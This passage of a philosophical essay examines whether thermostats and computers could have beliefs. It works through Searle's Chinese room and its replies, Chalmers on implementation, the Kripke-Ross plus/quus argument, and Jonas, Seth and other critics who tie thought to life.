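McCarthy describes his original claim correctly. It ascribed beliefs to "most machines capable of problem solving performance", but Searle extended it to most of the machines in the room, including a light switch, which solves no problems. The candle example, however, shows only that talk of beliefs is useful, and Searle can explain why. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. Without a thermostat, we would notice the cold and light a fire ourselves, and we apply the same words to the device that does this job for us. Searle later used the term "as-if intentionality" for talk that treats a thing as having beliefs when it has none.

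The psychologist John Marshall suggested that science might one day overturn the claim that thermostats lack beliefs, as it had overturned the claim that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered new facts about the inside of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. He said that to show thermostats have beliefs in the sense that he does, we would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle they had nervous systems. His reply answers someone who thinks that a belief is an inner fact we might have overlooked, but not Dennett, who agrees about what is inside the thermostat and denies that this settles whether it has beliefs.

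### The Chinese room

Searle's main argument is about programs, such as those Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although this isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description, called a script, of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that a machine running such a program literally understood the story.

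Searle imagined doing the machine's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and to him the characters are meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a second batch of Chinese, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, which is all that "formal" means here.
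3. They give him a third batch, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

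The people outside also ask him about stories in English, and he answers these in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English stories. He concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding, because he runs it without understanding the Chinese stories, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.

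Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he says a computer's understanding is not partial like his German: "it is zero". McCarthy and Dennett put the plain thermostat at the bottom of a scale that has people near the top, whereas Searle doesn't think it has any understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a more general version of the argument that Searle gave later. Programs are purely syntactic, because they specify operations on symbols by their form. Minds have semantics, because their states mean something. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, so a program alone is not enough for a mind. The thought experiment supports the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim.

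This argument applies to an electronic thermostat that calculates how fast the room is warming or learns when people are home, but not to a plain thermostat, because a coil of brass and steel runs no program. For Searle, a better program only gives the man in the Chinese room more rules to follow. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument against the enriched thermostat holds for every addition of computing power.

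### A camera and a motor

Some of Searle's critics thought the man in the Chinese room failed to understand the word for a hamburger because he never sees one. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle calls this the robot reply. It is relevant to the thermostat because Dennett makes the same sort of additions when he gives the thermostat an eye to see shivering people and an ear to hear reports of cold.

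Searle points out that the reply is inconsistent with strong AI, because if understanding needs the right causal relations with the outside world, running the right program is not sufficient for it. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors move the robot's limbs. He doesn't know this, and he goes on matching symbols as before.

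We can put the same man inside Dennett's enriched thermostat. When the eye detects someone shivering, a card with a squiggle on it drops into his tray. Following his rule book, he pulls the third lever, which starts the boiler. A different card arrives when somebody complains of the cold, and another when the calendar reaches December. After following a long chain of rules, he copies some symbols onto a form, and a dealer delivers fuel. He might be shivering himself and never guess that any of the cards were about cold. A new sensor would only give him more cards and rules.

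Jerry Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Searle had drawn the wrong conclusion about the robot. In Fodor's view, Searle had shown only that a connection running through a little man is the wrong sort to link a symbol to the world. Other connections might still be the right sort, and a real thermostat has no little man between its sensor and its switch.

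Searle replied that a causal connection adds nothing if the agent has no way of knowing about it. Suppose that egg foo yung causes one of the symbols in the room to appear. The man can't know this, so the symbol still has no meaning for him. Taken literally, this requirement is too strong, since a child can know what "cold" means without knowing how cold things affect her nerves. Searle presumably requires only that she understand the word. But he and Fodor disagree about whether the right causal connections could give a system that understanding.

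Dennett suggested a variation in which the robot's body is Searle's own. Searle answered that this could make a difference, depending on the rules. If a rule told him to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant. He would then be learning Chinese by attaching a meaning to a symbol, which goes beyond following the program. He could do this because he already had a mind and knew what salt was. The example therefore doesn't show how a thermostat, which knows nothing to begin with, could first attach a meaning to a symbol.

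Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a person over a large range of situations, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had intentional states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He says we ascribe intentional states to dogs and monkeys partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because we can see that their bodies are similar to ours. Searle therefore treats our success in predicting something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it as evidence that other discoveries may outweigh, whereas Dennett thinks nothing could outweigh it, because being a believer consists in being predictable in this way.

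### Water pipes and beer cans

Another group of critics blamed the kind of program. They suggested that instead of giving the computer facts about restaurants, we could have it simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. Searle found this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, since he thought the whole idea of their project was that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works.

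His answer was to replace the room's papers with a huge set of water pipes and valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has done so, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not what matters about the brain, its power to produce intentional states.

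Searle also used beer cans. In *The Myth of the Computer*, his 1982 review of a book that Dennett had edited with Douglas Hofstadter, he imagined a computer built from old beer cans, with levers to move them and windmills for power. The cans bang into one another in the same pattern as the neurons of a thirsty person, and at the end a can pops up bearing the words "I am thirsty". Searle thought nobody would suppose that this apparatus was thirsty. (The review also accused Dennett and Hofstadter of fabricating a quotation from Searle. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1982), Dennett admitted that they had misquoted him but denied that they had done so deliberately.)

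These examples need different support from the Chinese room, where Searle can report that he doesn't understand Chinese. Nobody can report what it is like to be a set of pipes, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he now relies on our intuition that waterworks don't understand things. The example offers no further evidence to someone who doubts that intuition.

Searle argues more generally that a simulation is usually not the thing it simulates. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he sees no reason to think that simulated understanding is real understanding. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that simulations keep some properties of what they simulate. He argued that a computer simulation would understand if understanding is essentially a logical activity, but not if it is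 a physical process like rain. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more precisely that a simulation of something is another instance of it if being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts of the system affect one another.

A program that simulates a thermostat, a room and a heater on a laptop doesn't warm a real room. But if we connect the simulated thermostat to a real sensor and a real heater, the laptop becomes a thermostat, because a thermostat only has to switch a heater correctly in response to the temperature. A simulated fire, by contrast, doesn't become a fire whatever we connect it to. We need another argument to decide whether understanding is more like a fire or a thermostat.

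### Whether the whole room understands

Searle described what he calls the systems reply as perhaps the most common. According to this reply, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored Chinese symbols. The whole system, rather than the man, understands Chinese.

Donald Walter, of the Brain Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, defended it in a short commentary called *The thermostat and the philosophy professor*. Searle had called it absurd that a man and some water pipes might jointly understand Chinese. Walter answered that neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace keeps a room's temperature within limits by itself, but together they do. In the same way, Searle sees, although neither of his retinas does.

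Walter's example shows that a system can do something none of its parts can do alone, but not that the room can understand Chinese. We can check whether the strip and the furnace control the temperature by watching a thermometer. The two sides have no such test for understanding, because Searle doesn't accept correct answers as proof of it.

Searle answers the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and the stored symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that the system doesn't understand it either, since it is only a part of the man. He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands, because we can describe it as processing information too.

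In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy held that Dr Jekyll does, if certain other conditions for understanding are met. In Stevenson's story, the two characters take turns using one body, but in Searle's case, Hyde interprets a program that specifies Jekyll. Jekyll therefore exists only because of what Hyde does, but Hyde need not know everything Jekyll knows.

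The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments that support McCarthy. David Cole imagined the people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would come from the program and its stored information, and wouldn't be true of Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle. Jack Copeland pointed out that part of a person may be able to do something the person can't. When a cricketer catches a ball, some part of his brain may solve tensor equations that he couldn't solve himself.

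These arguments show that Searle can't infer that the system lacks understanding merely because the man does, but they don't show that the system has any. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who also wrote commentaries on Searle's article, explained why it might have none even if Searle's reasoning is wrong. If the man received news in Chinese that his house was on fire, he would process the symbols correctly but would not hurry home. They argued that understanding must involve a system's own motives, perceptions and decisions, and that these could be entirely computational. On their view, an enriched thermostat could understand things if its makers organised it the right way, but most of Dennett's additions would not be enough.

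### Brains, other materials and consciousness

Searle thinks that mental states are natural features of the brain, caused by processes within it. When he sees a tree, for example, light from the tree reaches his eyes and sets off a series of nerve firings, which cause a visual experience of a tree. If the same firings occurred without a tree, he would have the same experience, but it would be a hallucination. He concludes that what his experience is about depends on what happens inside his brain, and that the outside world only determines whether he really sees a tree. Dennett, by contrast, thinks that a thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because a wire connects the thermostat to it.

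Searle allows that materials other than nerve cells might produce thought, but he thinks stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff. He mentions toilet paper because the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of it and a pile of small stones. Nobody expects to get milk by running a computer simulation of lactation, and Searle thinks people expect thought from a program only because they still regard the mind as separate from the body. He therefore accuses strong AI of a form of dualism.

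In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle connected thought with consciousness through his *connection principle*, which holds that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A sleeping householder still believes that his boiler needs servicing, because he could bring this belief to mind.

Searle argues for the principle from the fact that we always think of a thing in one way rather than another. The visitor who can't convert between temperature scales believes the room is below 20 °C but not that it is below 68 °F. Searle argues that no facts about the visitor's behaviour or neurons could fully settle which of these he believes. But while a belief is unconscious, it consists only of neurons. Searle concludes that it can be a belief about 20 °C rather than 68 °F only because the neurons can produce a conscious thought in which the difference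 would appear.

If the connection principle is true, nothing we add to a thermostat can give it a belief unless it also makes the thermostat capable of being conscious. But we can doubt Searle's claim about behaviour. The visitor will reach for his coat when he reads a Celsius thermometer and look puzzled at a Fahrenheit one, which seems a good reason to ascribe one belief to him and not the other. The Chinese room doesn't support the principle either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could think that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing two claims, since a system's states might mean something even if syntax can't make the system conscious of what they mean.

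### Whether a wall runs a program

In the Chinese room argument, Searle took for granted that computers manipulate symbols, and denied that this was enough for meaning. In the 1990s he argued that even symbol manipulation depends on an observer, so nothing computes in its own right. A machine's voltages are physical facts, but a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only because someone treats it as one. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) still accepts that a computer can simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate, in Searle's examples, the weather or the New York stock market.

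Almost anything could then count as a computer. Searle suggested that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in a wall must match the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program. An exchange in The New York Review of Books describes molecules, solar systems and beer cans as digital computers "in a trivial sense". If Searle is right, giving a thermostat more computing power adds no new feature to the device itself and only gives us more ways to describe it in computational terms.

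Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it would also have behaved as the program requires had its inputs been different. This requirement matters when we compare a wall with the thermostat that turns its heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. We could watch both for four hours and then label the arrangements of the wall's molecules to match what the heater did.

| Hour | Room | Heater | Wall's molecules | Our label for the wall |
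|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 °C | On | Arrangement A | "On" |
| 2 | 20 °C | On | Arrangement B | "On" |
| 3 | 21 °C | Off | Arrangement C | "Off" |
| 4 | 20 °C | Off | Arrangement D | "Off" |

These labels make the wall appear to have run the thermostat's program, but they match only the history that occurred, and the thermostat's rule also covers histories that never happened. If the room had stayed at 20 °C in the third hour, the heater would have stayed on, because the room would not yet have reached 20.5 °C. The wall's molecules would probably have been in a fifth arrangement, which has no label because we labelled only the arrangements that occurred. For complex programs, Chalmers also requires that different parts of the program's state correspond to different parts of the physical system, and that those parts affect one another as the program specifies.

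Chalmers also parodied Searle's argument that running a program isn't sufficient for having a mind. His version goes: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this overlooks the difference between a recipe on a page and the physical process of carrying it out. Likewise, a program does nothing until it is run, and running it consists of physical events that cause one another.

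If Chalmers is right, adding computing power to a thermostat really changes it, because it can then respond in more ways to more possible situations. This doesn't show that the change produces thought. But Searle's later argument also creates a problem for his earlier one. If symbols exist only for an observer, a computer has no syntax of its own, so it can't have "only syntax". It is a physical object with causal powers, like a brain. To show that it can't think, Searle has to show that its powers are not the kind that produce thought.

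### Which causal powers matter

Searle doesn't say which powers of the brain produce thought. Walter had asked him to say more about these powers, and in his reply to the commentators, Searle wrote that he didn't know how the brain produces thought and that apparently nobody else did either. Margaret Boden later objected that most of what we understand about neurons is how they carry information, and that their biochemistry matters to psychology only because it enables them to do this. If so, the powers that matter might be ones a computer could share.

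Searle could answer that we often know that one thing causes another before we know how. People knew that plants need light long before anyone understood photosynthesis. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts that brains cause thoughts, but it doesn't support his claim that water pipes don't cause them. He calls that claim empirical and thinks it evident, but he doesn't say how we could test it.

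In another commentary, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one by one with circuit chips, each of which gives the same outputs as the original cell for the same inputs. You would go on talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn thought Searle would have to say that at some point you stopped meaning anything by your words. Searle replied that he had never claimed chips couldn't produce intentionality, and that whether they could was an empirical question. But asking you would not help answer it, because the chips would make you say that you still understood English whether you did or not.

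The same problem would arise for a thermostat built from some new material. Searle allows that it might think, but he has ruled out its behaviour as a test, and he can't look for the right causal powers until someone finds out what they are. Chemists, by contrast, can find out whether an artificial leaf photosynthesises by testing it for sugar.

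## Other arguments that thought differs in kind from mechanism

Searle allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the causal powers of a brain. Other critics also deny that a thermostat with added sensors would think, but for different reasons, and some of them deny that any machine could.

### Forklifts and four-zone heating

In his 2012 blog post *Does a Thermostat Think?*, Gene Callahan objects to people who try to settle the question by pointing to what a thermostat can do. A forklift that lifts four tons doesn't have deeper thoughts about lifting than one that lifts one ton, and we wouldn't take a householder seriously who said, "Your thermostat doesn't think, but mine does: I've four-zone heating!" Callahan sees the same confusion in the claim that circuits that add numbers don't think, but circuits that play chess well obviously do. He doesn't deny that thermostats think.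 He notes that they do according to panpsychism, the view that everything in nature has some kind of mind, which philosophers as able as William James and Alfred North Whitehead have held.

He is right about four-zone heating. If each zone has its own thermostat with the three states McCarthy described, the system has 81 combinations of states instead of three. But no part of it responds to more than one zone, so we have no reason to ascribe any new kind of belief to it. McCarthy and Dennett could both accept this. McCarthy was reluctant to ascribe beliefs to cars despite their complexity. Dennett's additions were meant to make the device harder to reinterpret, and three more copies of the same circuit would not do that.

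Chess is a harder case for Callahan than the forklift. Lifting a load is not part of thinking about it. But a good chess program has to allow for what its opponent could do next, and choosing a move on that basis is at least part of what we mean by thinking about chess. Callahan could answer that the program only gets the same results as someone who thinks, but he would need a reason for saying so, and the forklift doesn't provide one. He also calls the question philosophical, not technological. Dennett can agree, because his account of belief is a philosophical claim. If that account is true, what a device can do settles whether it has beliefs.

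### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz offered a reason of the kind Callahan needs. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could perceive, enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as they would into a mill. He argued that they would find parts pushing one another inside, but nothing that explained a perception.

Leibniz enlarges the machine only to make its workings easier to see. He would expect the same result however many parts we added, since the visitor would just have more machinery to walk past. He used "perception" for a state, conscious or not, in which a single thing represents many things at once. A mill is many things, so he concluded that only a simple substance, which has no parts, can perceive.

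One reply is that the visitor is too close to the parts to see what they do together. Inside an enlarged thermostat, he would see a strip bend and touch a contact, but he would not see that the device keeps a room at 20 °C. Leibniz could answer that a visitor who knew how the strip was connected to the heater, and how fast the room lost heat, could work out that the temperature would stay near 20 °C. But Leibniz thinks no amount of knowledge about the wheels would let him work out that the mill perceives.

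This answer is more convincing about feelings than about beliefs. A visitor who traced every connection in Dennett's enriched thermostat could work out that it would buy fuel before the boiler ran out, and find another dealer if the first one closed. Dennett would say that the visitor had then discovered what makes it a believer, while Leibniz would say that he had discovered only more movements. The mill illustrates this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

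### Plus and quus

The philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, took a different approach. He argued that some of our thoughts are definite in a way that nothing physical can be. Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument and gives its structure as follows:

- (A) All formal thinking is determinate.
- (B) No physical process is determinate.
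- (C) Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Adding and *modus ponens*, reasoning from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", are examples of formal thinking. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, explains that something is determinate if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has. This has nothing to do with whether earlier events determine later ones.

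The case for (B) comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that until now, you have always used "plus" to mean a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5 to be consistent with what you meant before. All the sums you had done fit both addition and quus. Remembering that you told yourself you meant addition doesn't help, because the sceptic can ask what you meant by "addition". Most of us have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has some limit, and the sceptic can redefine quus with a number above it.

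Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function you meant. Ross accepts this reasoning for physical things but not for people. He also draws the stronger conclusion that machines don't add. He argues that adding means doing something that is definitely not quadding, so if nothing about a machine rules out quadding, it isn't adding, even when all its answers are correct sums. On his view, it only simulates addition ("The machine adds the way puppets walk"), and we call it an adding machine because we can rely on its results.

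### Why a larger machine doesn't help

Suppose a thermostat has sensors in two rooms and finds the average temperature by adding their readings and halving the total. Readings of 18 °C and 22 °C make 40, so the average is 20 °C. Quadding gives the same result as adding when both numbers are below 57, and no room in the house ever reaches 57 °C. Everything the thermostat ever does is therefore as consistent with quadding the readings as with adding them.

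Testing the circuit would not settle the matter. If we fed in 68 and 57 and got 125, or worked out from the wiring that we would, we would rule out quus with a limit of 57. But Ross can choose a higher limit. One of his examples is a function that agrees with addition for longer than anyone expects the universe to last.

A real circuit also has limits. If the thermostat stores each number in eight binary digits, the largest it can hold is 255. Given 200 and 100, it will lose the ninth digit of the total and give 44 instead of 300. An engineer would say that the circuit adds, but that this total is too large for it to store. But the same circuit also performs, without error, an operation in which totals start again from 0 after 255, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. More digits would raise the limit but not remove it. With sixteen, the circuit will get 300 right, but it will give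 4,464 for 40,000 and 30,000.

Antonio Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, makes the point with a device even simpler than a thermostat, a wire that passes on the electrical pulses it receives. The computer scientist Edward Stabler had used the wire to argue that a physical device can follow a mathematical rule without anyone interpreting it. If three pulses go in, three come out, so the device follows the rule of giving back the number it was given. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if more go in. We could then describe it either as a limited device for giving back the same number or as a perfect device for "quidentity", which gives back the same number up to ten and zero beyond that.

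Stabler answers that the wire would pass on eleven pulses if it kept working normally for long enough. Ramos-Díaz replies that this assumes what Stabler needs to prove. If the device is supposed to follow quidentity, passing on eleven pulses would be a malfunction. A thicker wire would improve the device under one description and spoil it under the other, and we cannot determine from the copper which description is correct.

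Peter Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, objected that computer circuits do differ in definite ways, as an and-gate differs from an or-gate. Feser answers that whether a circuit is a working and-gate or a faulty gate of another kind depends on what its designer intended. The difficulty also arises for a gate that works perfectly. If its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high, it is an and-gate when high voltage stands for 1 and an or-gate when high voltage stands for 0.

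The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that facts about a person's surroundings might help to fix what the person is thinking, even if facts about the brain alone don't. Feser replies that the brain and its surroundings together are like one very large machine, and we can still ask whether its next step is a correct addition or a malfunction in something that quadds. If he is right, connecting the thermostat to every room in the house would not help settle which function it computes. Neither would adding a second circuit to check the first, because we could ask whether the second circuit was checking for addition or quaddition.

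Another objection is that a complete description of the thermostat's atoms seems to pick out a single function, because we could use it to predict what the thermostat would do with any pair of numbers, including the pairs that would make it break down. But this function would not be addition, because every real device fails on some inputs. Ramos-Díaz argues that following a rule also requires a difference between right and wrong answers, and a description of what the thermostat would do does not identify which of its answers are mistakes.

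### Whether people add

People also break down and make mistakes, and nobody lives long enough to do every sum. The physicist Robert Oerter therefore argued that if Ross's reasoning shows that an adding machine can't add, it also shows that a human being called Hilda can't. Feser (2013) replied on his blog that Oerter had begged the question, because the two sides agree that the machine is purely physical but disagree about whether Hilda is. Feser concludes that she isn't, on the grounds that she can add and nothing purely physical can.

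Feser's logic is sound, but he still needs a reason to believe that Hilda's thinking is determinate in the way that the machine's workings aren't. Kripke's sceptic originally doubted whether people's thinking is determinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* treats the puzzle as one about anything with content, whether a word or a thought.

Ross holds that thought is determinate because the consequences of denying it are unacceptable. Feser gives four objections to the denial. First, it implies that nobody has ever added anything, which is very implausible. Second, it conflicts with the existence of mathematics and logic, which the sciences rely on. Third, if nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then nobody has a valid argument that thought is indeterminate. Fourth, to deny that we ever really add, we must already have a definite idea of what adding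 is, and that idea is itself a determinate thought.

These are serious problems for anyone who says that people never add, but someone can reject (A) without saying that. Ross complains that, on his opponents' view, we could not even castle in chess, only simulate castling. His example suggests how they could reply. Moving a king and a rook counts as castling because chess players share rules and correct one another, and nothing in a player's mind has to settle every possible future game. Perhaps people add in the same way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes this as Kripke's own answer, on which a way of applying a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction, and not because of some inner fact about the person who applies it.

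Feser answers one version of this, Dillard's suggestion that people can be said to mean the same thing as long as their words don't draw blank stares or puzzled looks from others. Feser points out that many people will nod along to the argument that rain always makes the streets wet, the streets are wet now, and so it must be raining. The argument is invalid, and would remain so even if every logician came to accept it. He adds that a nod is as open to interpretation as a word. His objection is strong against the view that correctness is whatever people happen to accept. It is weaker against someone who points to a long practice of giving proofs and finding errors in them, although Feser could ask what makes it a fact that the people in that practice follow one rule of proof and not another.

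Ross also needs to explain what about Hilda's intellect makes her add rather than quadd. Saying that the intellect is immaterial doesn't explain this. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state unlike any other, and objected that this left the nature of the state completely mysterious. Feser replies to the sceptic by distinguishing the intellect from mental images. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 1,002, but we understand the difference. The example shows that understanding isn't the same as picturing, but not that understanding isn't physical, since a computer can store the numbers 1,000 and 1,002 without picturing anything.

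So Ross's argument separates the thermostat from a person only if we already accept that human thought has a definiteness that neither physical facts nor shared practices could give it. Even then, it would apply to fewer states than the argument about the enriched thermostat does. Following Aristotle, Feser thinks some states directed at an object are entirely material, such as a dog's desire for food, though he thinks the dog lacks concepts. A critic could therefore accept (C) and still wonder whether an enriched thermostat might have states like the dog's. Feser would say no, because he thinks a machine's functions come from its makers, whereas a dog's functions are its own.

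Barman and colleagues use the same puzzle for a different purpose. They tested language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, on addition problems with longer numbers than those in their training. The models were almost always right on numbers of familiar length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned patterns limited to their training rather than the rule for addition. Ross's view doesn't depend on how accurate the models are, because he thinks that even a machine that always gave the right answer would not be adding.

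### A device with no needs

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold, but it doesn't need the room to be warm. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this point the basis of a critique of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. He published it in 1953 and included a version in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

Jonas was responding to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. They counted a torpedo's pursuit of a ship as purposeful because the torpedo corrects its course by signals from the ship. Jonas objected that they had confused carrying out a purpose with having one, since the torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who fired it. The torpedo has something like senses and limbs, but an animal's senses and limbs are also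 connected by its concern for what it senses, which it has because it must find food and avoid danger to stay alive.

He traced this concern to metabolism. An organism has to keep replacing the matter it is made of, or it ceases to exist. A machine exists whether it is running or not. We can switch off a thermostat in May and it will still work when we switch it on again in October, but a mouse would die if all its activity stopped.

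Adding sensors doesn't change this, and neither does letting the thermostat buy fuel, as Dennett does, because the fuel runs a boiler that serves the people in the house. We could make the thermostat more like an animal by running it on electricity generated from the boiler's heat, so that it would lose power if it failed to order fuel. But Jonas could still point out that it would sit undamaged on the wall until somebody lit the boiler again.

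Jonas's ideas influenced the enactivists, a group of philosophers and scientists who hold that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana had described a living cell as a system that produces the parts that produce it. In 2002, Andreas Weber and Varela combined this description with Jonas's ideas and argued that such a system has a point of view from which some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to a bacterium that can live on it.

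In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that this account doesn't explain how things could go better or worse for a system while it survives, since a system that merely produces itself is either still going or not. He added the requirement that the system respond to changes that are bringing it closer to the limits of its survival, and act to move away from those limits. A thermostat also responds when the temperature nears a limit, but that limit comes from the dial, not from what the thermostat needs to survive. If we turn the dial to 5 °C, the thermostat will keep the room at 5 °C and be no worse off.

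The neuroscientist Anil Seth gave a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from inside the body. Predictions about the heartbeat or blood chemistry mainly help to keep these within safe bounds. Seth proposes that our most basic experiences, such as moods and the feeling of being alive, come from this regulation. He also argues that we can't neatly separate what a brain computes from what it is made of, as we can separate a program from its computer, because each neuron is a living cell that has to maintain itself. He concludes that consciousness probably depends on life. He considers artificial consciousness unlikely on the present course of AI, but more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

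Seth argues for this as a hypothesis and doesn't claim to have proved it. He also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so his view leaves open whether an unconscious device could have beliefs. Jonas's argument gives us a good reason to deny that a thermostat wants anything. But to show that the thermostat can't believe the room is cold, he would also have to show that only a creature with needs can have beliefs. That is plausible if beliefs have to matter to whoever holds them, but many of our own beliefs, such as that 5 is a prime number, have little to do with staying alive.

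### Machines built to have needs

Someone who accepts Jonas's argument might still ask whether engineers could build a machine with needs of its own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed starting with robots made of soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout. Each robot would have the task of keeping its internal condition within the range in which it can keep working. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, and Man and Damasio thought it might develop something equivalent to feelings.

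In 2022 Man and Damasio, with Hartmut Neven, tried a version of this in software. They built a neural network that sorted pictures of handwritten digits, and made the digits change how quickly the network's own artificial neurons learned, so that classifying a picture had consequences for the network itself. The network coped better than an ordinary one when the correct labels kept changing. The result shows that this kind of vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but not that the network needed anything in Jonas's sense, because its designers chose which changes counted as harmful and could have copied the network and restarted it at any time.

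A soft robot comes closer to meeting Jonas's requirement, since a tear would damage it. But it would still exist when switched off, and someone else would have made its parts. To satisfy Jonas fully, engineers would have to build a machine that continually made and replaced its own parts and fell apart if it stopped. His argument doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, and it might simply be alive. His objection therefore applies to every thermostat described so far, but leaves open whether some other artificial device could think.

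### Dreyfus, Penrose and the Vatican

Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose rejected strong AI without claiming that thought has an essence that machines lack. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday situations through bodily skills and a sense of what matters, which programmers can't turn into a complete list of facts and rules. He later wrote that a network would require a body and needs like ours to learn as we do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic, above a certain strength, leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their understanding can't consist in following such rules. He suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. The usual reply is that mathematicians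 can see that the statement is true only if they know that the rules are consistent, and they may not be able to know this about rules complicated enough to describe their own reasoning.

Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and the other for culture and education, wrote in their January 2025 note *Antiqua et nova* that AI systems can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think. In their view, researchers call a system intelligent because of the results it produces, whereas human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body and a spiritual soul, lives among other people and seeks the truth. Like Ross, they draw on Aquinas's account of the intellect, but they give more weight to the body and to what people learn by living in the world. They conclude that we should regard AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. They present this as part of a Christian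 understanding of the person, so a reader who doesn't share it would need a further argument, such as Ross's.

### What each critic would accept

| Critic | What would be enough | Whether an artificial device could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Callahan | He doesn't say, but greater capacity alone would not show it | He leaves this open |
| Leibniz | A simple substance that perceives | No, because a machine has parts |
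| Ross and Feser | An intellect that is not wholly physical | No, if the device is purely physical |
| Jonas | A living body that must keep itself going and cares about doing so | Only if the device were alive |
| Di Paolo | A system that produces itself and acts to stay within the limits of its survival | Perhaps, if engineers could build one |
| Seth (on consciousness only) | Probably life, or something very like it | More plausible as machines become more like living things |
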